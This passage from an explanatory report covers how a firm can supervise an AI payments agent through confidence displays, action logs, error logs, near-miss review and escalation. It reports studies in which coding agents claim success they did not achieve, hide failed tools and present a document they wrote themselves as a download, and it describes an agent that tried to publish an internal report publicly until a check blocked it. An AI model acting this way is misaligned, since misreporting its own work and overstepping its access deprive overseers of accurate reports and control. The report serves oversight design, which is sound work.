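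The payments firm should therefore state the scope of each run before it pays for a better check. "Pay this week's invoices" does not specify whether the agent may pay disputed invoices or those of another department. "Pay undisputed invoices that match an order from this department" gives both the agent and the check a rule to apply.

### Replacing a person or adding to one

Whether an automated check should replace a person depends on how well that person would have checked. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully. The tester experiment suggests that few people keep reviewing that carefully for long.

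The firm can use the value of a check to decide where to keep a person checking payments. Suppose, using the March figure for illustration, that software stops 83% of wrong payments. About 3.4 wrong payments a week would get past it. If a person then caught 60% of those, each check would be worth about 80 cents and cost 2 dollars, so the software should replace the person for an average payment. A check by a person would still be worth its cost where an error would cost more than about 1,000 dollars.

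That threshold assumes people can catch what the software misses, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands the automated check missed. At that rate, a second look by a person is worth paying for only where an error would cost more than about 11,000 dollars. The person can add more by getting information the software doesn't have, for example by phoning the supplier about a new bank account, than by looking at the same invoice again.

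Some users of auto mode already decide what to check based on the stakes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action himself when the agent works on live systems. Managers and engineers at two other firms still approve messages to other people themselves, much as the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wished they could. One of those firms, Nuro, had earlier built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic published these customer stories to promote the product, so they show how people can divide the work but not how often it goes wrong.

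People can also come to trust an automated check without evidence. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that it is working. But some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the figure doesn't include any harmful actions the check allowed. To find those, someone has to examine allowed actions, so the payments firm should draw part of its random sample from payments its software has passed.

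## Showing how uncertain the agent is

The payments firm's risk score uses signs that software can observe from outside the agent, such as a new bank account or an unusual amount. The agent could add another sign by rating how certain it is of each payment. These ratings help only if the agent gives low ratings to the payments that are wrong, and if a low rating leads the clerk to look at the evidence. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt both conditions.

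### Where an estimate comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, then chooses among them. Software can turn these probabilities into an estimate of certainty with almost no extra computation, if the vendor provides them. But they measure how predictable the wording is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may split the probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any uncertainty about the capital of France.

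Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is easier and works with any model. Lin and colleagues report that these percentages tend to be high, round numbers, and that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more overconfident.

Another method is to run the task several times and see how often the results agree. If four runs out of five choose the same account number, the confidence estimate is 80%. But five runs cost five times as much, and they can all make the same mistake, such as choosing a fraudster's account because they all read the same fraudulent invoice.

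A separate checker, such as a program, a test or a second AI model, can also supply the estimate, but checkers differ greatly in quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do scientific research, with software that verifies mathematical proofs at the top and a model's own opinion near the bottom. In one case it cites, the developers of a chemistry agent found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

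The payments firm doesn't need a confidence estimate for an account number, because comparing the number with the supplier file gives a definite answer. Estimates are more useful for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a vague invoice covers one delivery or two. They won't reveal that the supplier file itself is out of date.

### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate is *calibrated* if the share of correct results matches the stated certainty, so that 95% of the payments marked "95% certain" are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the marks separate correct payments from wrong ones. Suppose that over eight weeks the agent gives its 8,000 payments one of two marks:

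| Agent's mark | Payments | Wrong | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% certain | 200 | 30 | 85% |
| 99% certain | 7,800 | 130 | 98.3% |

The 95% mark is overconfident by 10 points, but it is still useful because a payment with that mark is about nine times as likely to be wrong as one marked 99%. If the agent instead marked every payment "98% certain", the marks would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of all payments are wrong, but they wouldn't help the clerk choose which to open. A display needs calibration so that the clerk can judge whether a check is worthwhile, and discrimination so that the clerk can choose which payments to check.

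Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher mark than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The agent's marks in the table score only 0.58, because 130 of the 160 wrong payments have the higher mark. The 200 payments that the firm's risk score ranks as riskiest each week contain 15 of the 20 errors, and separating them from the rest would alone give an AUROC of 0.78.

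Models' confidence scores are often well calibrated but mediocre at discriminating between correct and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests of models answering factual questions. In its simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers also discarded 52% of the correct ones.

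The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated probability that an item is correct, and *y* is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each correct payment marked 95% adds (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.9025. The average for the 200 payments is 0.1375. Marking them all 85% would lower it to 0.1275. To improve it further, the agent would have to distinguish payments that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. If it could mark 100 of them at 97%, with three wrong, and the other 100 at 73%, with 27 wrong, the average would fall to 0.113.

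When errors are rare, almost any set of marks gets a good Brier score. The two marks in the table score 0.0195 over all 8,000 payments, and the useless 98% mark scores 0.0196. A vendor's Brier score therefore means little unless the firm compares it with the score of a constant mark.

### Small doubts over a long task

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to pay a foreign supplier, and each step has a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of getting the whole payment right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 50 steps it is 61%, and with 100 it is 37%. A screen that shows 99% for each of the 20 steps looks reassuring, even though nearly one in five such payments would fail.

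Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each step to get the chance for the whole task magnifies small errors. For a 20-step task, an estimate of 99% per step gives an 82% chance of success overall. If the true chance per step is 97%, the overall chance is only 54%.

However, steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50%. They found similar dependence when a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, did simulated household tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no missteps, but 62% had none, because missteps clustered in the same runs. Multiplying also doesn't account for the fact that agents can sometimes recover from a failed step.

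The alternative is to ask for the chance that the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent using the same model as the one that wrote the code reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
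|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' confidence estimates barely separated good code from bad, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made partway through usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would often have interrupted good work. Agreement between models was no more reliable. Before work began, all three models forecast the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

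Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%, but roughly doubled the cost per review. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad code, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave much better calibration. With the other two models, the instruction lowered estimates more for bad code, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

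Newer models with higher success rates have replaced all three, so the measured gaps are out of date. But a more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 questions that required looking up information. It answered 72% correctly, more than an older open model did, but its calibration error was twice the older model's.

Every model tested was overconfident late in its runs, when a supervisor has the least time to act. In the household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps, the small model Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts of success were worse than chance. Their AUROC was 0.29, so failed runs tended to have higher forecasts than successful ones. Using the number of steps taken so far to predict failure gave an AUROC of 0.77, because failing runs went on longer.

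A supervisor may therefore learn more from how a run is going than from the agent's stated confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate estimator on features of the agent's process. The payments firm could start with a cruder method, such as flagging any payment that takes the agent twice as many steps as usual.

### Forms of display

The firm can present the same uncertainty about a bank account in several ways:

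| Form | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "85% certain" | The firm can test it against results | People disagree about what it measures |
| Verbal phrase | "I'm not sure this account is right" | Quick to understand | Vague, and hard to test |
| Set of possible answers | The old and the new account number, side by side | Shows what the clerk has to settle | A long list takes time to work through |
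| Highlighted passage | The account number in red | Directs the clerk to one place | May mark unusual wording instead of an error |
| Listed assumption | "Assumes the supplier sent the email of 3 May" | Suggests a specific check | Omits assumptions the agent didn't identify |

A statistical method called *conformal prediction* uses past cases to decide how many answers to include in a set so that the right one is among them at least, say, 95% of the time. This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones. In a long task they often don't, because the agent's earlier decisions change what it encounters later.

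Sets and listed assumptions seem best suited to payments, because both show the clerk what to look up. This judgement is based on the task, since most of the experiments tested numbers, phrases and highlights on people answering questions.

### What people do with a display

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of verbal expressions of uncertainty. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". These participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than those who saw no such phrase. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The researchers placed the phrases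 at random on right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows that wording can make people more careful, but not how they respond when the phrases mark the answers more likely to be wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to readers. In its experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC values of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the internal probabilities contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

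Steyvers and colleagues then analysed cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because most participants knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A clerk who sees an item marked as doubtful but has no supplier file to consult has the same problem.

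Numbers and labels showing an AI's confidence have had small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer, with or without an indicator of confidence or sources. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. Ratings differed by about the same amount between correct and incorrect answers. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Participants were rating a screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the study doesn't show whether an indicator would change what someone checks.

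*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured whether people checked an AI's answers. The 192 participants each got eight hard medical questions with AI answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or follow links. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted, while a comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

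Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step did not increase agreement, but people who saw them did fewer searches and opened fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the step scores seem to have replaced checking that they should have prompted, which is a problem for designers who might choose them as the careful option.

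### How a display can weaken supervision

A high confidence score can discourage checking partly because people misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and heard "confidence" explained as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, and how closely it followed its source. One person assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A payments clerk who reads "99% certain" this way would skip the check the firm pays them to do.

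Errors with high scores are also easy to miss. A clerk who opened only the 200 payments marked 95% could find at most 30 of the 160 wrong ones. The other 130 would go out marked 99%, and any discovered later would damage the clerk's trust in the scores. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of low confidence, because people react badly to mistakes made with high confidence.

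If that advice is taken too far, warnings become so common that people ignore them. Yona and colleagues point out that when a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, even if they match the model's average error rate. Warnings can also make people undervalue good work. In an experiment described in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people who saw uncertain passages highlighted rated the model lower in every category than people who saw no highlights, and the researchers suspected that the highlights had caused too much doubt.

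When an agent gives no confidence score, people tend to judge its certainty from the writing. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer without helping them tell right from wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users also tend to trust answers with references, even when the sources are irrelevant or invented. The payments firm should limit the agent's explanation of a match to a line or two.

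### Designing the display

The firm first has to choose what to score. If a whole payment gets one score, the clerk can't tell whether the problem is the account, the amount or a possible duplicate. Scoring each of these separately shows where the problem is and helps the agent match its response to the cause. If the instruction was ambiguous, the agent should ask what the clerk meant. If a fact is missing, it should look it up, and if a tool returned conflicting results, it should repeat the query or try another source.

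The clerk needs to see a doubtful mark during the payment's one-day hold, early enough to phone the supplier. High marks don't need to appear at all, since they require no action and may discourage checking. For payments in the random sample, the software should hide every mark until the clerk has recorded a decision. Otherwise the clerk may check payments marked 99% less closely, and the sample will underestimate how often those are wrong.

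Each mark should then lead to a particular action. Lin and colleagues recommend judging an action by how much intervening now would improve the result, compared with letting the agent carry on. Suppose two payments each have a 10% chance of going to the wrong account, and a phone call costs 5 dollars and catches 90% of such errors. A mistake with the first would cost only 20 dollars because the supplier would return the money, so the call is worth 1.80 dollars and the clerk shouldn't make it. A mistake with the second would lose 4,000 dollars for good, so the call is worth 360 dollars. Although the two payments are equally uncertain, only the second should produce the message "Phone the supplier before 4 p.m."

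Finally, the firm has to keep the marks accurate. It can record each mark with the result and correct the display, for example by showing 85% whenever the agent reports 95%. The results should come from the random sample, which has to be large enough to support a correction. Three errors among 20 payments marked 95% are weak evidence that the marks are wrong, since perfectly calibrated marks would produce at least that many about one time in 13. Thirty errors among 200 would be almost impossible if the marks were calibrated.

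A correction of this kind improves calibration but can't add discrimination. When Lin and colleagues corrected the forecasts from Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error fell almost to zero because the corrected forecasts were all about 11%, the success rate averaged over every step at which the model made a forecast. This average was lower than the 32% of runs that succeeded because long runs, which mostly failed, counted for more. A single correction can also hide problems in part of the work. For another model, it reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence late in runs almost unchanged. The payments firm should therefore correct the forecasts for domestic and foreign payments separately.

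Updating the agent's model makes the old corrections unreliable, even if the new model makes fewer errors. Before switching, the firm can test the new version on a few hundred past payments with known correct details, without sending any money, and compare the marks with the results.

The clerk's expectations also need to change after an update. Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to revise their beliefs about an AI system, so the clerk will probably assume "95%" means what it did in the old version. The firm could print the record since the update next to each mark, such as "30 of 200 wrong". Until it has checked enough payments, it could print "no record yet".

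## Designing logs and reports

An error count such as "30 of 200 wrong" needs a record of what the agent did, which results somebody checked and what they found. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed accidents with automatic equipment on poor feedback rather than too much automation.

One of Norman's examples is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead, the officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction.

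In another case, an autopilot hid the effect of a fuel leak by turning the control wheel. All three crew members could see the wheel, but the pilots noticed it only after the second officer pointed out an odd fuel reading. When Norman joined an informal simulator replay, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. So a payments firm could keep a complete log of an agent's actions, and the clerk could still miss the agent's mistakes.

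Norman's evidence is a few incidents and a thought experiment, and he conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a machine comment as usefully as a colleague. AI agents can now comment fluently on their own work, but they can also report comparisons they never made, a problem Norman didn't have to consider. A first officer who says the control wheel feels heavy has usually felt it.

### Plan, action log and self-report

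Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compare three records that an agent leaves. For one payment, they might look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent, before the work | "I'll compare the account with the supplier file, then queue the payment" |
| Action log | The surrounding software, during the work | Opened invoice; request for supplier file failed; queued payment |
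| Self-report | The agent, after the work | "Payment queued, account verified" |

Only the action log shows that the comparison never happened, but an entry for opening the supplier file doesn't prove that the agent read the right line. The firm should store the log where the agent can't edit it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls between them. They first measured how much of the action log the self-report leaves out:

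omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to ÷ all actions)

On average, reports omitted 90.6% of the logged actions. Much of this was because the reports were short, as readers want summaries to be. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, each of which could match only one action, so even a perfectly accurate report of that length would omit 93% of the log.

The second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could rebuild. A language model saw only the self-report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log:

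recoverability = 2 × correctly listed actions ÷ (listed actions + actions in the log)

The average was 0.20, which they describe as about a fifth of the log. That slightly overstates the coverage, because a list of seven correct actions for a 59-action session would score 0.21 while covering only 12% of the actions.

How much the reports left out barely depended on how the work had gone. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor can therefore tell little about the quality of the work from how complete the report is.

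In sessions with a stated plan, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report also tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse, because it compares kinds of action and most reports contain few claims, and it doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead. But a clerk who reads a report that matches the plan shouldn't take the match as evidence that the agent followed the plan.

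Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but their method failed validation. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. They agreed with the model on only 55. The model judged 66 of the 99 claims to be supported by the log, while the researchers judged 36 to be supported. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from their estimate that 35% of claims lacked support.

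A firm that uses an AI model to compare reports with logs should run the same test on that model. If the model were too lenient, the agent would look better than it is, and the firm could not tell this from the model's output.

### Reports that conceal failure

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by hand with the underlying records to get a better estimate of false reporting. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

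Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated the agent's success, often after it had done real work. One agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version of the software. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the next attempt. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out such a problem.

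False reports may account for a growing share of the problems with coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for cases in which a developer objected to the agent's behaviour. Inaccurate self-reports by the agent occurred in 23% of these cases, and that share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 even as objections became rarer overall. The method misses false reports that developers believed. These three studies also draw on the same public collection of coding sessions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

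Agents are especially likely to hide a failure when a task turns out to be impossible. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 AI models on tasks in a deliberately broken environment. In one set of tasks, the answer was in a file but the file-reading tool didn't work. Depending on the model, 27.5% to 97.5% of replies didn't disclose the failure. When agents couldn't download a document, some wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

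Newer models have replaced all 11, and the rates apply only to tasks designed to fail, but the design lesson doesn't depend on the exact rates. Guo and colleagues found that strict answer formats made concealment more common. If the payments agent must fill in "account verified: yes or no", it has no place to record that the supplier file was locked. The form needs a third option, "could not compare", and the software should fill in the answer wherever it can.

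Automated checking of reports can work better than the failed validation suggests. Yang and colleagues asked a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims by comparing reports with records. Without further guidance, it flagged 60% of the claims that the researchers had labelled unfaithful. With a checklist based on the kinds of false claim they had seen before, it flagged 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. A checklist for payments might include checking whether the evidence concerns this supplier, this invoice and this week's file.

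### Traces that people can search

Giving the clerk the whole record instead of the summary doesn't solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the *trace* of a web-browsing agent. A trace combines logged actions and screenshots with the agent's descriptions of them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

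In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive. One believed the agent's statement that it had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart held two.

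The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but doesn't show how well the agent carried them out.

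For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
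| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they made only two more correct judgements than with the old one. Judging by the reported averages, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements were about right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real gain or loss in accuracy.

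The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, and the design may explain it. The interface showed a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace indicated that the agent had met it, even if the agent hadn't. The researchers suspect that these ticks reassured people. If so, the interface made the agent's own claims look like an independent check.

### Linking claims to evidence

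A summary should therefore start with the task's requirements and show a tick beside each one only if something other than the agent has checked it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action to the logged action, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. For example, "Payment queued" can link to the bank software's record, while "Account verified" needs a link to the comparison with the supplier file. If the log contains no such comparison, the interface can flag the claim.

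Yang and colleagues would also have each claim name the item it concerns, the conditions of the check and what remains unverified. The agent's report that it "queued 1,000 payments, all accounts verified" might become:

| Result | Payments |
|---|---|
| Account matches the supplier file | 961 |
| Account differs, payment on hold | 4 |
| Could not compare, because the file has no entry for the supplier | 35 |
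| Not checked: whether the supplier file is up to date | All 1,000 |

The software supplies the counts, and the agent adds only its assumptions, such as that two similar invoices are for separate deliveries. The clerk now knows to start with 39 payments.

Links can also reassure people who never follow them. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present. Clicking on one of the four held payments should therefore open the invoice beside the supplier file, with both account numbers visible, so that the clerk compares the numbers instead of just noting that a source exists.

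### The error log

An action log usually doesn't show whether the result was right. For that, the firm needs a second record, an *error log*, which contains what people and other independent checks found. One entry might concern an invoice that a supplier sent twice:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Domestic invoice, regular supplier | Separates work the agent does well from work it does badly |
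| Check and method | Software compared the invoice number with past payments and found no match; no person opened the payment | Shows which errors the check could have found |
| Error found | Second payment of a 1,150-dollar invoice that the supplier had re-sent under a new number | Groups similar errors |
| How it came to light | The supplier phoned about another order and mentioned two payment notices | Separates errors caught by design from those caught by luck |
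| Severity | Possible loss 1,150 dollars, actual loss none | Stops many small errors from hiding a few large ones |
| Near miss | Yes; the payment was still in its one-day hold | Identifies luck that may not recur |
| Model version | Version 3.2, in use since 4 May | Shows whether an update changed the error rate |
| Correction | Clerk cancelled the payment; software now also compares supplier, amount and order number | Shows whether anyone fixed the cause |

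Stating the possible loss is more useful than giving a label such as "moderate", because people apply labels inconsistently. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently graded the severity of 100 cases and agreed on only 71. Some harms, such as leaked bank details, have no obvious price, so they will need a written description.

The log also needs a short line for every check that finds no problem, giving the payment, what it was compared with and the result. Without these lines, the firm can't tell a payment that someone verified from one that nobody opened. The log needs to show that difference to counteract the loop in which less checking makes an agent look better.

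### Dividing by verified payments

Using the wrong denominator can even reverse the trend in the error rate. Suppose the clerk checks a random 400 of 4,000 payments in the first month. In the second month, the clerk is busy and checks only 100, and an update doubles the agent's error rate. The catch rate stays at 60%.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Payments verified | 400 | 100 |
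| Errors found, on average | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Errors found ÷ all 4,000 payments | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| Errors found ÷ verified payments | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| The same, ÷ catch rate | 2% | 4% |

A manager who divided the errors found by all payments would conclude that the agent had become twice as reliable, and might give it more freedom just as its work was getting worse. Dividing by verified payments shows the decline. With so few checks, the clerk would find no errors in about one such month in eleven, so the firm should display the number of checks beside the error rate.

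The duplicate in the example entry doesn't belong in this calculation because it was found through a phone call, not the random sample. Adding errors found by luck to the numerator, without adding the payments they came from to the denominator, would make the rate too high. The entry is still useful because it revealed a kind of duplicate that the software couldn't detect.

### Near misses

The aviation industry has been learning from harmless errors for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

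NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the reporting system that grew out of the accident. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report incidents voluntarily and confidentially. NASA runs the system instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter and send alerts about hazards to organisations that can act on them. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

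People also have a reason to report promptly. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, one condition for being protected from a penalty is that they send the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Reports do little good if nobody looks for patterns in them. In 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. Records from October 2021 to December 2024 already showed 15,214 close encounters there between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters, among 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 cases, or about once in every 11,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

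The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had not analysed these data sufficiently or acted in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reported testimony that the FAA had mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Managers had also often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

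A near miss can even make people feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. Their later research with Matthew Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. The payments clerk might likewise remember the duplicate as proof that the one-day hold works, although the hold would not have helped if the supplier had phoned a day later.

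The error log should therefore state what would have happened without the lucky event, and someone should search past payments for the same pattern, which in the example is a pair of payments with the same supplier, amount and order number. The firm should review each near miss individually and also review the month's near misses together. It still needs the random sample, because it can't calculate an error rate from voluntary reports without knowing how many incidents went unreported.

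### Costs in reading time and privacy

If each payment takes the agent 20 steps, a week's action log has 20,000 entries. At three seconds per entry, reading the whole log would take almost 17 hours and cost about 670 dollars, a third of the cost of checking every payment. So the firm should have software search the log, and the clerk should open a payment's entries only when he or she has a reason to.

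The error log is much cheaper, at about 50 dollars a week for 250 checks, if each check gets a line that takes ten seconds and each of the nine or so errors takes four minutes. Mitchell and colleagues accept that richer logs help but argue that they aren't enough, because people rarely examine every detail and an explanation can anchor their judgement.

Logs also contain sensitive information. Tang and colleagues had to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and login credentials from their material, even though developers had chosen to publish it. An action log for payments could contain suppliers' bank details, private emails and the agent's passwords. The firm should keep passwords out of the log and delete old entries after a fixed period. For most purposes, the last four digits of an account number and the result of the comparison are enough. Removing more can make it impossible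 to reconstruct an error, so a few authorised people may need access to the full records.

A log that records who made each check and how long it took is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse such data to judge performance. A clerk who expects blame for each missed duplicate may leave near misses out of the log. The firm could follow NASA's example and have someone outside the clerk's line of management receive the reports and remove the clerk's name before anyone else reads them.

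## Designing escalation paths

Even if a log records that a payment was doubtful, someone still has to decide about it before the money leaves. Suppose that at 4 p.m. on Monday the agent queues a $4,000 payment to a packaging supplier. The invoice lists a new bank account, and an email of 3 May announced the change. If a fraudster sent that email and the payment goes out, the firm will probably never recover the money. The one-day hold gives the firm until 4 p.m. on Tuesday to get the question to someone who can answer it.

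### What triggers an escalation

The agent can raise the question itself, and it may have useful information, such as that the email came from an unfamiliar address. But if the agent treats the email as trustworthy, nothing prompts it to raise the question, so the firm shouldn't depend on it to do so.

An automated check can instead respond to a fact, in this case the mismatch between the account number and the supplier file. Auto mode, the check in Claude Code, did something similar inside Anthropic. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

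A fixed rule is enough to compare two account numbers, so the check doesn't need an AI model like the one in auto mode. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer an AI check as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control that check. With a fixed rule, the clerk can at least see why the rule stopped a payment.

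Sometimes a check has too little evidence to settle whether an action is allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with three verdicts: allowed, violation and unknown. Blocking every unknown action is safe, but it also stops legitimate work. Under this policy, agents finished 76.7% of legitimate tasks when the monitor's records were incomplete, compared with 83% to 88% when the records were complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The payments firm could do this when a supplier has no entry in the file.

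The supervisor can also escalate to someone with more authority. The clerk might do this because the supplier doesn't answer the phone, or because five suppliers have changed accounts in one morning. That pattern could mean that someone has broken into the firm's email, and a check of one payment at a time would miss it.

### How many alerts are real

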